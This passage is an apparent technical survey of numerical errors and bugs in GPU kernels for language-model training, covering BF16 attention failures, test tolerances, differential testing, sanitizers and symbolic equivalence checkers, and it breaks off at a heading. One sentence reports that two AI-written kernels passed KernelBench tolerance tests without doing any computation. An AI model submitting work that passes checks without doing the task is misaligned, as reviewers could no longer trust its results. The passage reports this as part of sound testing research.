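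Qiu and Yao tested the chain by changing one part of the computation at a time. The run failed even when only the second layer used FlashAttention, and replacing FlashAttention in that layer alone prevented the failure. Processing the whole sequence as a single block did not help, which ruled out the block-by-block method as the cause. Computing O in FP32 helped, even for just six of the layer's twelve attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation), as did using FP32 for only the product of the weights and values. During 100 steps leading up to the failure, the accumulated error in δ stayed positive.

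Qiu and Yao's fix changes what softmax subtracts when the maximum is tied. If the tied maximum is positive, the kernel subtracts a multiple of it, such as twice its value. If it is negative, the kernel subtracts nothing. The softmax result is the same in exact arithmetic, but no weight is exactly 1 before normalization any more. With this change, a small GPT-2 trained for 600,000 steps and a medium one for 100,000 without an explosion. Qiu and Yao also found ties and similar error matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, though they did not show that it would fail.

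### A second source of error

The fix failed in a later experiment. In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 450-million-parameter model with Qiu and Yao's released code, and training stalled. The model's attention scores had become large, and subtracting twice the maximum made the weights so small that their sum fell below a safety limit in the code. The team stopped that run at 13.2 billion tokens.

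The same model with ordinary FlashAttention-3 trained normally for 25 billion tokens. Then its gradients grew a thousandfold, and it finished training at 50 billion tokens with a loss 0.2 higher than a matched run with FP32 attention. The FlashAttention-3 run never crashed or produced an invalid number. To find the source, Chen and colleagues froze the model at 33.6 billion tokens and recomputed the backward pass of attention in FP32 for two of its 24 layers. The median size of the whole model's gradient fell from 5,354 to 18.

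Part of the error again came from O. The kernel scales each score and subtracts the maximum in a single instruction that rounds the two parts differently, so the largest score does not always become exactly zero. Developers had known about this since 2024 but treated it as a rare problem with extreme inputs. The fix is optional in FlashAttention-2 and missing from FlashAttention-3. When Chen and colleagues added it, the run stayed stable and its final loss was only 0.01 to 0.02 above the FP32 loss. But the query gradient still had a median error of 219% on inputs saved from the failing run.

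The remaining error arises after the forward pass. In exact arithmetic, the score gradients in each row sum to zero, so any component shared by all the keys cancels. Rounding the gradients to BF16 can break this cancellation. Suppose four keys share a first coordinate of 65,536 and the score gradients are 1 + 3/1024, −1, −3/1024 and 0. BF16 rounds the first gradient to 1, so the row sums to −3/1024. Multiplying by 65,536 and by attention's scale factor of 1/8 gives −24, but the correct answer is 0. Summing in FP32 cannot help, because the gradients have already been rounded.

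Chen and colleagues' method, GProj, restores the zero sum after rounding. It cut the median error for the queries to 0.34%, and training with it reached the same final loss as training with FP32 attention. It made each training step 4.7% longer, compared with 33% for their fastest FP32 kernel.

The training comparison used one random seed and one model, which lacked query-key normalization, a common technique that keeps attention scores from growing. In smaller, more conventional models at a normal learning rate, the gradient error stayed below 1%. The result shows that a run can look stable while some of its gradients are badly wrong, but not how often this happens in large models.

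In these cases, the code computes the right formulas, and each rounding step adds only a small error. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the error is small and unbiased on the numbers that training actually produces than to ask whether it is rounding error or a bug.

### What developers do about it

The usual precaution is to multiply in a low-precision format and add in FP32. The general rule, from Hallman and Ipsen, is to keep each partial sum small relative to the precision used to compute it. But FlashAttention already adds in FP32, and its failures came from rounding before or after the sum.

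Rounding error can also build up when ranks combine their gradients. In *DeepSeek-V4*, ranks send the gradients of the expert layers in BF16, which halves the traffic. An ordinary reduce-scatter passes partial sums from rank to rank and could round them to BF16 at every step. DeepSeek instead uses an all-to-all to deliver the separate gradients, and each rank then adds the ones it receives, using FP32 for the sum. This rounds each gradient to BF16 only once, however many ranks take part. The rounding is stochastic, so a number a quarter of the way from one BF16 value to the next rounds up a quarter of the time.

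Compilers can introduce errors through "fast-math" options, which trade accuracy for speed. DeepSeek turns these off by default in TileLang, so a programmer who wants an approximate exponential or logarithm has to request it by name. It also matches TileLang's rules for simplifying formulas to those of NVIDIA's compiler and lets programmers specify the order of addition. A TileLang kernel can then produce exactly the same bits as a handwritten CUDA kernel, so comparing the two requires no tolerance. DeepSeek reports that the kernels remain competitive in speed with these defaults.

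### Choosing a tolerance

Exact agreement usually isn't achievable, so a test needs a tolerance. *Numerical Discrepancy Between torch.nn.attention.flex_attention and F.scaled_dot_product_attention*, a post on PyTorch's forum, compares two attention kernels in the same model. Their outputs differed by about 0.001 in the first layer and by 0.3 to 0.5 by layer 12. The poster asked whether this was normal rounding or a bug, and what tolerance a test should use.

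Comparing both kernels with an FP32 reference is a better test than comparing them only with each other, because either one could be wrong. The comparison should be made one layer at a time on the same inputs, so that errors from earlier layers don't accumulate. The table above gives a rough idea of how much error to expect. If a kernel can run in FP32 as well as BF16, switching it to FP32 is an even more direct test. This makes u 65,536 times smaller, so rounding error should almost vanish, while the error from a wrong formula will stay the same.

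An FP32 reference has to be computed at full FP32 precision. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, PyTorch can run FP32 operations in TF32 mode, which uses only the first 10 bits of each input's fraction, so multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix can change its values. PyTorch leaves TF32 off by default for matrix multiplication but on for convolutions.

Engineers also have to choose what to measure the error against. PyTorch's standard comparison scales the allowed error to each element, so an element close to zero can fail because of harmless noise. AWS Neuron's *Module-Level Accuracy Test Guidelines*, written for Amazon's AI chips, scale the allowed error to the largest element in the array and suggest 1% for attention. If the largest element is 10, every element may be off by 0.1, plus a small fixed allowance. The noise no longer causes failures, but a kernel that replaced every element smaller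 than 0.1 in magnitude with zero would also pass.

A loose tolerance hides any bug whose error falls within it. A kernel that averages 4,096 similar numbers but leaves one out is off by about 0.02%, less than a single BF16 rounding can cause. Testing only outputs can also miss large errors in the gradients. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the attention output was off by 0.2% and would have passed a 1% test, but the error in the query gradient was 101 times as large as the gradient itself. The choice of inputs matters as much as the threshold. Across Chen and colleagues' artificial test cases, FlashAttention-3's query gradient had a median error of 0.26% and a maximum of 4,794%.

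If the tolerance is too tight, the test rejects correct kernels, including faster ones that add numbers in a different order. It also produces so many false alarms that engineers may loosen the tolerance until the test passes. The tolerance is then based on the error of the kernel being tested, so the test can miss a real bug.

Some checks avoid the problem because the exact answer is known. In a language model, the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output must equal its value vector. FlashAttention-3's output differed from the value vector in 6 of 96 specially constructed cases, which revealed the faulty instruction. But correcting only the first token's row hardly changed the model's gradient, because most of the error came from other rows.

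## Testing a custom GPU kernel

Most of a kernel's output has no known answer to check against, although the first token's attention output does. Engineers therefore rely on differential testing, in which they run the new kernel and a simpler reference implementation on the same inputs and compare the results. Vu and Tan (2026) explain in *RACER* why this suits kernels. A few dozen operations account for nearly all of a language model's computation, and each has a precise mathematical meaning, so a trusted version almost always exists, usually in PyTorch. Most kernels also only turn input arrays into output arrays, so it is easy to run two side by side.

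### Four typical mistakes

GPU memory is one long line of numbered cells, so a kernel has to calculate where each element of a matrix is. The distance from the start of one row to the start of the next is the stride. It often equals the number of columns, but not when the matrix is part of a wider one:

```
# X is the left half of a matrix with 1,024 columns
x = X[row * 512 + col]       # wrong
x = X[row * 1024 + col]      # right
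```

Both versions handle row 0 correctly. For row 1, the wrong version reads the right half of row 0. It would still pass a test on a complete 512-column matrix, because the stride there is also 512.

Kernels usually process data in pieces of a fixed size, called tiles, and the last tile may be only partly full:

```
i = block * 256 + thread
out[i] = f(x[i])             # wrong
if i < n: out[i] = f(x[i])   # right
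```

Without a bounds check, a kernel launched with four blocks of 256 threads covers 1,024 positions even if the arrays have only 1,000 elements, so the last 24 threads read and write past the end. The missing check makes no difference when the arrays have exactly 1,024 elements.

In the next example, 128 threads each copy a number into shared memory and one thread adds them up:

```
shared[thread] = x[thread]
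barrier()                    # the mistake is to leave this out
if thread == 0: total = sum(shared[0:128])
```

Without the barrier, thread 0 may read entries that the other threads have not written yet. This is a data race, which occurs when two threads access the same memory, at least one of them writes, and nothing enforces the order of the accesses.

The last mistake is to read memory that nobody has filled:

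```
buffer = allocate(4 * n bytes)     # n numbers of 4 bytes each
set_to_zero(buffer, n bytes)       # wrong
set_to_zero(buffer, 4 * n bytes)   # right
```

The wrong version clears only a quarter of the buffer. The rest holds whatever an earlier operation left there, and if those values happen to be zeros, the output is still correct. The barrier and buffer examples are simplified versions of sample programs in *Compute Sanitizer*, NVIDIA's manual for a set of checking tools that comes with CUDA.

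*An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (Gao, Bi and colleagues, 2026) classified 300 closed problem reports from seven libraries, including FlashAttention, Triton and CUTLASS (NVIDIA's building blocks for matrix multiplication). In just over half of the reports, users could not install, load or build the software. In 53 reports (18%), the operation finished but gave wrong outputs or gradients. Mismatched memory layouts, including wrong strides, caused 12 of the 300 problems, invalid memory access caused 7, faulty coordination between threads caused 5 and wrong indices caused 4. Ordinary logic errors, such as a wrong formula or condition, caused another 22.

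### Choosing a reference and inputs

A good reference implementation is simple enough to check by reading and more accurate than the kernel. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) gives an example from Liger-Kernel, an open library of training kernels. For one element of a gradient, the BF16 kernel returned 0.00146484, and the answer in 64-bit arithmetic was about 0.00146491. PyTorch's own BF16 version returned 0.0018158, which is 24% too high, so a test that used it as the reference rejected a correct kernel. The reference should also be independent of the kernel. Vu and Tan found existing tests that passed because they shared the kernel's faulty logic.

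The test then needs a range of shapes: at least one that does not divide evenly into tiles, one smaller than a tile, the largest that the run will use, and an array that is a slice of a larger one. Gao and colleagues describe several faults that only certain shapes reveal:

- In the xFormers library, an attention kernel stored a count of remaining columns as a signed 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On longer inputs the count overflowed and the output became NaN, the floating-point code for an invalid number.
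- One FlashAttention kernel failed when each attention head had 8 or 16 dimensions, but worked with 32.
- Another attention bug, a masking error, appeared only when the query and key sequences had different lengths.
- A CUTLASS example launched a 4 × 4 grid of thread blocks for an output that needed 8 × 4, and left part of the result uncomputed.

Normally distributed random numbers are a reasonable first choice of test values, but they rarely contain exact ties, long runs of zeros or sums that nearly cancel. *RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) draws its inputs from ten families of distributions that cover these cases, as well as awkward magnitudes and the masks and indices that decide which branch the code takes. Unusual values are worth including because numerical bugs can depend on specific inputs. *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated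 Bug Detection* (2026) examines 397 of these bugs and gives this dependence as one reason they are hard to find. Its detection tool reported 226 bugs in 186 mathematical functions from four libraries, and developers have confirmed 60.

A fuzzer automates the search for test inputs by changing inputs at random and keeping the ones that reach new parts of the program. According to *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (2026), the leading fuzzer, AFL++, can track only the part of a GPU program that runs on the CPU, so the branches inside a kernel do not guide its search.

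Before each run, the test should fill the output buffer with NaN, so that any element the kernel fails to write is easy to detect. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues found two AI-written kernels that did no computation and still passed the tolerance tests of KernelBench, a common benchmark. This can happen when the output buffer reuses memory that still holds the reference implementation's answer.

### Comparing outputs and gradients

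PyTorch's standard comparison accepts an output o against a reference value r if

|o − r| ≤ atol + rtol × |r|.

For BF16, the defaults are rtol = 0.016 and atol = 0.00001, which allow an error of about 0.032 on a reference value of 2. Developers often set their own values, and Shi found some tests with far looser ones. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, one test used 0.5 for both in most of its cases, which allows an error of 1.5 on a value of 2. The test also compared only one output head and channel. It missed a wrong memory offset that corrupted the output when a sequence began partway through a chunk of data.

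To measure how much such tests catch, Shi planted 124 small faults in kernels from three libraries. Some shifted the mask at the end of a row by one position, and others cut off the low bits of a result instead of rounding it. Tests with four kinds of fixed tolerance each caught between 59 and 83 of the faults. Shi's method calculates the allowed error for each element from the inputs and the places where the kernel rounds. It caught 116, with no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct code.

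The backward pass needs its own comparison because it can have its own bugs as well as rounding error. Gao and colleagues describe a version of FlashAttention that let users switch off blocks of the attention matrix. The forward pass skipped those blocks and matched the reference, but it did not save the list of active blocks, so the backward pass computed gradients as if every block were on. The gradients were severely wrong but finite, which made the error silent. A test can catch this by sending the same output gradient back through the kernel and the reference and comparing the gradients of every input, which for attention are the queries, keys and values.

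### Checking memory and timing

Comparing outputs does not show whether a kernel used memory properly. NVIDIA's compute-sanitizer monitors a program as it runs and has four tools, which the engineer runs separately.

| Tool | What it reports | Typical mistake it catches | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| memcheck | access outside allocated memory, misaligned access | missing bounds check | can miss an overflow into a neighboring buffer |
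| racecheck | conflicting accesses in no fixed order | missing barrier | covers shared memory only |
| initcheck | reads of memory that nothing has written | uninitialized buffer | checks only global memory by default |
| synccheck | misuse of barriers | a barrier that some threads skip | does not look for missing barriers |

A wrong stride usually points to a valid address with the wrong contents, so none of these tools reports it, and only comparing outputs can catch it. For the missing barrier in the example above, racecheck reports 508 conflicts because each of the 127 other threads writes 4 bytes that thread 0 may read too early.

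NVIDIA recommends running memcheck first because racecheck and initcheck do not check for invalid addresses. Memcheck can add padding after each buffer, so that a small overflow lands in memory that no kernel should touch. PyTorch's caching allocator requests large blocks of memory from the driver and divides them among arrays. Memcheck can then miss an overflow from one array into the next, unless the engineer turns caching off for the test.

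Racecheck's restriction to shared memory matters more. Wu and colleagues found that a missing barrier in PyTorch 2.8 allowed one thread to write a gradient while another was rescaling it. Gradients are in global memory, which racecheck does not check. A clean report also covers only the executions that racecheck monitored, and it does not show whether the kernel computes the right function.

A simple way to look for races anywhere in memory is to run the kernel several times on the same input and compare the results bit by bit. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues also insert short delays before selected memory accesses to change which thread reaches the memory first. They had an AI agent plant synchronization faults in 100 kernels, which produced 143 faulty versions that ran. Their test caught 92 of these, 90 of them without any delays. Of the 51 it missed, 28 contained a race that never changed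 the output. Another 20 had a conflict inside a single warp, where the delays could not separate the threads, and the remaining 3 had the fault in code that never ran.

Planted faults are probably easier to find than the races that survive in released code. In three very large kernels that fuse many operations, Vedadi Gargary and colleagues found four causes of varying output, three of which showed up consistently only with added delays. Wu and colleagues found that a kernel in FlashMLA, an attention library from DeepSeek, lacked a barrier before reusing a buffer. The kernel passed all 1,534 test cases. When they added a delay before one of the reads, it gave wrong outputs in 637 cases. With the barrier in place, it passed every case under the same delay.

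Some correct kernels fail a bitwise comparison because their threads add floating-point numbers in an order that can vary between runs. Only one of the 100 kernels in the planted-fault study did this, so false alarms should be uncommon, at least for simple kernels.

### Four blind spots

To look for bugs that had escaped testing, Vu and Tan built Racer, a tool that compares two kernels as algebraic expressions instead of numbers. They applied it to 2,408 kernels from 41 GitHub repositories and found 82 bugs in 23 libraries. Six were already known, and developers or independent contributors had confirmed 41 of the other 76 by the time of the study. Vu and Tan also identify four blind spots in differential testing.

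**Rare input values.** The hardshrink function returns zero for inputs from −λ to λ, inclusive, and leaves other inputs unchanged. The attorch library's version is wrong only at the two end points, which it also leaves unchanged. With λ = 0.5, for example, it returns 0.5 for an input of 0.5 instead of 0. A normally distributed number rounds to exactly 0.5 or −0.5 about once in 30 million draws in FP32, but about once in 500 in BF16, which can represent far fewer values. The same random test could therefore easily miss the bug in FP32 and find it in BF16.

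**Inputs that are not arguments.** A kernel in the Triton-distributed library sums an array by having each thread block add its partial sum to one output cell. The program allocates the cell but never sets it to zero. If the cell already contains c, the result is s + c instead of the correct sum s. A test can miss this bug because memory often contains zeros during testing, which makes the result correct.

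A test of a kernel's output can miss writes outside the output array. In the flash-linear-attention library, the backward pass of the squared-ReLU function handles 4,096 elements per block and has no bounds check. For an array of 64 elements, it writes 64 correct results, plus 4,032 values into the memory after the array. A test that checks only the 64 results passes, although the kernel may have overwritten another array.

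The InstanceNorm kernel in the FlagGems library has a bug that causes errors smaller than the test tolerance. InstanceNorm subtracts the data's mean and divides by √(v + ε), where v is the variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The kernel stores r = 1/√(v + ε) and later recovers v from r to update a running average of the variance. Since 1/r² = v + ε, it should subtract ε, but it adds ε and gets v + 2ε.

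With ε = 0.00001, the effect depends on the variance:

| True variance | Recovered variance | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00002 | 0.002% |
| 0.01 | 0.01002 | 0.2% |
| 0.00001 | 0.00003 | 200% (three times too large) |

Typical test data has a variance near 1. The running average usually gives each new value a weight of only 0.1, so one update is off by 0.000002. PyTorch's default tolerance for FP32, its strictest common setting, allows an error of about 0.000011 for a value near 1, so the test passes.

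Vu and Tan warn that such an error can compound over millions of steps and make training fail. That seems unlikely for this bug, because training normally rescales with the current variance, and the running average is used only after training. The bug would instead affect the finished model. If the true variance is 0.00001 and the model divides by √(0.00003 + ε) instead of √(0.00001 + ε), its outputs are 29% too small.

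### How many of these bugs testing could find

Vu and Tan also judged whether an ideal differential tester would find each bug. This hypothetical tester has an independent reference, starts from a configuration that can trigger the bug, and tries every possible input value. They compared these judgments with the results of actual compute-sanitizer runs.

| Why tests missed the bug | Bugs | Ideal differential tester | compute-sanitizer |
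|---|---|---|---|
| Rare input values | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Memory contents or settings that tests did not vary | 11 | 0 | 4 |
| Writes outside the output | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Error below the tolerance | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 52 | 40 | 11 |
| Total | 82 | 47 | 18 |

The two methods overlap little. Seven of the kernels the sanitizer caught in the last category read past the end of a buffer without changing the output, which comparing outputs cannot detect. Together, the ideal tester and the sanitizer would find at least 61 of the 82. Neither would find any of the four data races, which are also in the last category.

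The 40 bugs in that category that the ideal tester finds are the most useful result for someone writing tests, because finding them requires no rare value or new method. A log-softmax kernel in FlagGems always normalized along the last axis of an array, even when the caller specified a different one. An attention kernel in attorch used head 0 for every head, so all heads gave the same output. A rotary-embedding kernel in vLLM, which encodes each token's position by rotating pairs of numbers, paired each number with one half a vector away when the model needed adjacent pairs. An ordinary comparison with an independent reference would catch any of these bugs if it used the right setting.

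Vu and Tan argue that more test cases cannot remove the blind spots. This is true if the tests only add random inputs, but better tests can narrow several of the blind spots. Filling memory with NaN before the run would expose the missing zero in Triton-distributed, since any number plus NaN is NaN. Placing known values after the output array and checking whether the kernel changed them would expose the squared-ReLU overflow. Testing InstanceNorm on data with a variance of 0.00001, and comparing the recovered variance by relative error, would show the factor of three. However, the engineer has to think of each check in advance, and a different bug may need a different check.

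The 82 bugs are also weak evidence of how many errors testing catches overall, because they remained after developers had tested and released their code. Bugs fixed before release rarely leave a public record. Testing probably still catches most errors during development, since a wrong index or a missing term usually changes many outputs by far more than the tolerance.

Tests are also quick to write and run. A comparison with PyTorch takes a few lines of code, and Vedadi Gargary and colleagues' search for races took a median of 88 seconds per kernel, while proofs of the same kind of kernel took hours. A test runs the final machine code on the actual chip, so it also covers the compiler, the driver and the rounding. Methods that treat numbers as exact would accept the FlashAttention kernels whose BF16 rounding errors ruined training.

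## Proving a kernel correct for every input

A test compares a kernel with its reference implementation on a limited number of inputs. Equivalence checking tries to prove that the two give the same output for every input of a given shape. The main technique is symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of numbers. Vu and Tan illustrate it with two short programs:

```
A:  total = x + y
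    result = total * total

B:  result = x*x + 2*x*y + y*y
```

Program A produces the expression (x + y)², and program B produces x² + 2xy + y². A computer algebra system, which expands brackets and cancels terms, then simplifies the difference:

(x + y)² − (x² + 2xy + y²) = 0.

The programs therefore agree for all x and y, and the proof required no test values. If B contained xy instead of 2xy, the difference would be xy, so the programs would give different results at, for example, x = y = 1.

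This proof treats x and y as exact real numbers, but in BF16 the two programs can return different results. For x = 21 and y = 0.5, A returns 462 and B returns 460, while the exact answer is 462.25. The difference is only rounding error, which doesn't occur in the checker's exact arithmetic, so the checker needs no tolerance for it.

To check a kernel, the tool gives every element of the input arrays its own symbol. Each arithmetic instruction combines earlier expressions into a larger one, until every output cell holds an expression in terms of the inputs. A kernel has many threads that share memory and can run in different orders, so a proof has to cover all these orders as well as all the inputs.

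### Ruling out data races

*GPUVerify* (Betts, Chong and colleagues, 2012) deals only with the threads. It presents a tool of the same name that looks for two kinds of fault within a thread block, data races and barrier divergence. Barrier divergence occurs when some threads reach a barrier and others don't. Chip makers' documentation was vague about what should happen then, so the team ran a small kernel with a barrier inside nested loops on hardware from NVIDIA, AMD, ARM and Intel, and got four different results.

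Threads can run in far too many orders to try them all. Because a race always involves just two threads, GPUVerify considers two arbitrary threads of the block. It records which shared addresses each one reads and writes between barriers, then uses a theorem prover to look for a conflict. If no two distinct threads can conflict, the block has no race. For loops, the tool looks for an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass, so it does not have to check each pass separately.

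GPUVerify automatically verified 49 of 71 kernels that were not used in its development. This verification does not check the values a kernel computes, so a kernel that filled its output with zeros could pass.

### Proving that two kernels are equal

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presented Volta, the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. One of its examples is softmax on four numbers, with one thread per number. In the simple version, thread i writes e^(xᵢ) to shared memory, waits at a barrier, adds up all four entries and divides its own entry by the sum.

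Volta runs thread 0 until it reaches the barrier, then thread 1, and so on, and records every memory access. If the barrier were missing, thread 0 would read the second entry with nothing to order that read after thread 1's write, and Volta would report a race. With the barrier in place, the first output is

e^(x₀) / (e^(x₀) + e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + e^(x₃)).

The second version keeps a running maximum, as FlashAttention does. If M₁, M₂ and M₃ are the maximums of the first two, three and four numbers, the first output is e^(x₀−M₃) / D, where

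D = ((e^(x₀−M₁) + e^(x₁−M₁)) e^(M₁−M₂) + e^(x₂−M₂)) e^(M₂−M₃) + e^(x₃−M₃).

When Volta multiplies this out, M₁ and M₂ cancel, and every term of D contains the factor e^(−M₃). The numerator also contains this factor, so it cancels, leaving the first expression. If a programmer forgot the factor e^(M₂−M₃), M₂ would remain in the result and the proof would fail.

Volta runs the threads in only one order. This is enough because Driscoll and colleagues proved, using the proof assistant Agda, that if a kernel Volta accepts finishes in one order without a race or a deadlock, every other order produces the same expressions. The theorem requires that the number of threads, the array sizes, the memory addresses and the outcome of every branch do not depend on the data. Most matrix multiplication, convolution and attention kernels meet these conditions. A kernel that picks the highest-scoring experts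 for each token does not, because what it does next depends on how the scores compare.

For this class of kernels, Driscoll and colleagues show that their method is sound and complete:

- **Sound** means that if the method finds two kernels equal, they give equal outputs for all real-valued inputs and all thread orders.
- **Complete** means that if the method finds two kernels different, their outputs really do differ for some input, so there are no false alarms.

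Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A checker that always answers "different" is sound, and one that always answers "equal" is complete.

Completeness is harder to prove because two expressions can be equal in ways that the checker's rules might miss. The proof covers sums of the form p₁e^(h₁) + p₂e^(h₂) + …, where every p and h is a polynomial in the inputs and no two exponents are equal up to an added constant. Such a sum is zero for all inputs only if every p is zero. Roughly, one exponential eventually outgrows the others, so the other terms can't cancel it and its p must be zero. The same argument then applies to the remaining terms. The checker therefore only needs to combine terms whose exponents are equal up to an added constant and test whether each combined coefficient is zero.

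Volta verified three FlashAttention-style kernels this way in under three minutes each. Z3, a widely used general-purpose solver, could not decide whether even one output element was correct. The completeness proof does not cover nested exponentials, and Volta's code handles maximums with extra rules outside the formal proof. Volta also does not support square roots, which normalization layers need.

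Volta also found races in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial that speeds up a summing kernel in stages. It proved that the first four versions were equivalent and rejected the last three, which relied on the threads of a warp running in lockstep without a barrier. NVIDIA no longer guarantees lockstep execution.

### Checking a whole launch

Volta compares one thread block of the new kernel with the corresponding block of the reference, so it can't handle two kernels that divide the work differently. It also stops at instructions it doesn't support. Vu and Tan tried it on the 82 bugs they had found with their own tool, Racer. Volta stopped at unsupported instructions in 41 cases and detected only nine of the bugs.

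Racer executes every thread block and can follow several kernels that run in sequence. It works on PTX, so it can check kernels written in CUDA or Triton. The user supplies two programs, the shapes of their arrays and the launch settings. Racer assigns a symbol to each uninitialized memory cell, so the proof covers any value an earlier operation might have left there.

The rotary-embedding bug in vLLM, where the kernel paired the wrong numbers, shows how a check proceeds. For a vector of four numbers, x₀ to x₃, the first outputs are

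c x₀ − s x₂ (faulty) and c x₀ − s x₁ (correct),

where c and s are a cosine and a sine from a table. The difference is s(x₁ − x₂). Racer sets s and x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 0, and gets 1 instead of 0. An engineer can run both kernels on this input to confirm the bug.

Racer returns one of three verdicts:

- **Equivalent:** it has proved the difference to be zero in every output cell.
- **Inequivalent:** it has found a specific input for which the outputs differ.
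- **Unknown:** it could do neither for at least one cell.

If the algebra system cannot simplify a difference to zero, Racer evaluates both expressions at the same input with exact fractions, or with strict error limits for functions such as exponentials. A nonzero difference proves that the kernels differ. If the difference is zero, the kernels may still differ at other inputs, so Racer then uses Z3 to search for rare ones, such as the boundary value at which x > λ and x ≥ λ give different answers. An Unknown verdict is not by itself evidence of a bug, but Vu and Tan found six of their 82 bugs by inspecting these cases by hand.

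Racer runs threads using **lockstep scheduling**. Each thread of a block runs until it exits or reaches a barrier, and no thread continues past the barrier until all the required threads have arrived. This alone could hide a missing barrier, because Racer might happen to run the writing thread before the reading one. Racer therefore records all reads and writes between barriers and reports any that conflict, regardless of the order in which it ran them. Data copied asynchronously becomes available only after the kernel has waited for the copy. When several threads add to the same cell, Racer combines their contributions at the end, since the order of addition makes no difference in exact arithmetic.

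**Shape reduction** saves repeated proofs. In a product of two 2 × 2 matrices, two of the output cells are

C₀₀ = A₀₀B₀₀ + A₀₁B₁₀ and C₁₁ = A₁₀B₀₁ + A₁₁B₁₁.

The expression for C₁₁ is the expression for C₀₀ with row 0 of A replaced by row 1, and column 0 of B replaced by column 1. Suppose Racer has proved that both kernels compute C₀₀ correctly. If the same renaming turns each kernel's expression for C₀₀ into its expression for C₁₁, the proof holds for C₁₁ too. A cell that does not match, perhaps because of a mistake at the edge of the matrix, needs its own proof. For one linear-attention kernel, 16 proofs were enough for 2,048 output cells, and verification time fell from 205 to 17 seconds. Across 40 correct kernels, the average time fell from 14.5 to 6 seconds.

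*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) saves time by checking only a few of a kernel's output cells for all inputs. This can find a bug quickly, but it proves the kernel correct only if the check covers every cell.

Racer proved 1,698 of 2,408 kernels (71%) equivalent to a reference in at least one configuration and found no sign of a bug in any other configuration. It found a possible bug in another 197 (8%) and ran out of time on 14. It could not execute the remaining 499 (21%), for reasons such as data-dependent memory addresses or synchronization that it does not model.

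### Kernels that copy and compute at the same time

The fastest recent kernels are harder to check because they use separate producer and consumer warps. SentryWard, by Wu and colleagues, handles the barriers that coordinate them. Their main example multiplies a 128 × K matrix A by a K × 128 matrix B, in slices of 64 along K. It has three barriers, called full, empty and mma_done. Each slice goes through these steps:

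1. The producer warp waits on empty, which signals that the tensor cores have finished reading the previous slice. The buffers are then free.
2. The producer announces on full how much data is coming and orders two copies, one from A and one from B.
3. As each copy finishes, the copying unit subtracts its size from the amount outstanding on full. When the amount reaches zero, the consumer warp can continue.
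4. The consumer orders the tensor cores to multiply the two tiles and add the product to a running total. When they finish, they signal empty, or mma_done after the last slice.

All four warps of the block then wait on mma_done and copy the total to global memory. Without this last wait, the output depends on timing.

SentryWard first fixes the shapes and unrolls the loops, so each thread has a finite list of instructions. Because kernels reuse their barriers, it simulates the kernel once and records which round of a barrier each signal and wait belongs to. From this it builds a graph in which an arrow from one event to another means the first must happen before the second. Some arrows come from the order of instructions within a thread. Others come from the barriers, because a round ends only after all its signals have arrived, and a wait for that round returns only after the round has ended.

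At this stage the graph describes a single run. It holds for all runs if each signal and wait falls in the same round regardless of timing. Wu and colleagues give a set of checks on the graph and prove that a kernel passes them if and only if it meets this condition.

One of the checks is new because the amount outstanding on a barrier can rise as well as fall. Suppose the producer announces the two tiles separately instead of together. Each tile has 128 × 64 = 8,192 elements, and the outcome depends on whether the first copy finishes before the second announcement:

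| Step | Second announcement in time | Second announcement too late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A announced: 8,192 outstanding | A announced: 8,192 outstanding |
| 2 | B announced: 16,384 | A copied: 0, consumer starts |
| 3 | A copied: 8,192 | B announced: 8,192 |
| 4 | B copied: 0, consumer starts | B copied: 0 |

In the right-hand column, the tensor cores may multiply a tile of B that has not arrived. SentryWard looks for any set of signals that could bring the count to zero before the round is complete. Here it finds such a set, the announcement and copy of A, and rejects the kernel. The original version passes because it announces both tiles at once.

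If the kernel passes, SentryWard can use the graph to check all schedules for races at once. Two conflicting accesses race if no path of arrows connects them. In the correct multiplication kernel, a path leads from the tensor cores' last write to the end of the mma_done round, then to each thread's wait, and on to that thread's read. Leaving out the wait breaks the only path, so SentryWard reports the race even if its simulation ran in a harmless order.

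In a kernel without races, each read gets the same value under every schedule, so SentryWard can write each output as a single expression. For row t and column j, the kernel computes

Σᵢ Σₘ A[t, 64i + m] B[64i + m, j],

where i runs over the slices and m from 0 to 63. The reference has one sum, Σₖ A[t, k] B[k, j]. SentryWard matches the terms by setting k = 64i + m and checks that every k from 0 to K − 1 occurs exactly once. A kernel that dropped a single term would fail this check.

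### What SentryWard found

Wu and colleagues ran SentryWard on 189 kernel configurations from 12 libraries and compilers. It verified 105 of them, in a median time of 14.9 seconds, and flagged 64 for possible faults in synchronization or memory use. It could not prove that two others matched their references, and a manual check found that both were wrong for some inputs. Another 17 had data-dependent control flow, which SentryWard does not support, and one exceeded the limits of the analysis.

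The study describes 15 selected findings, which cover 26 kernels when variants of the same kernel count separately. Developers confirmed most of these findings, and other people had independently reported or fixed the rest. This suggests that at least 40% of the 64 flags were real bugs, but the study does not report how many of the others were. Ten of the flags are for the same problem in variants of FlashAttention's forward pass. The work led to fixes in CUTLASS, FlashMLA, FlashInfer and vLLM.

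A fault in the code does not always produce wrong answers. In one CUTLASS kernel, threads could signal that a block of memory was free before they had finished reading from it. Wu and colleagues added the missing wait, but the machine code stayed the same because NVIDIA's compiler was already inserting one. The original kernel worked only because of this compiler behavior, which NVIDIA does not guarantee. The missing barrier in FlashMLA was more serious, since a short delay was enough to make that kernel's output wrong.

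Programmers often add extra barriers because a missing one is hard to find. Wu and colleagues took 95 kernels that had passed the synchronization and memory checks and deleted waits and barriers one at a time, keeping each deletion only if the kernel still passed. They kept deletions in 83 kernels, which removed 37.7% of all the synchronization steps that the 95 kernels executed. The median gain in speed among the 83 was only 1%, but one kernel's running time fell by 15% on a B200. These deletions are safe only for the shapes that SentryWard checked, because a barrier that does nothing for one shape may be necessary for another.

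### What the proofs leave out

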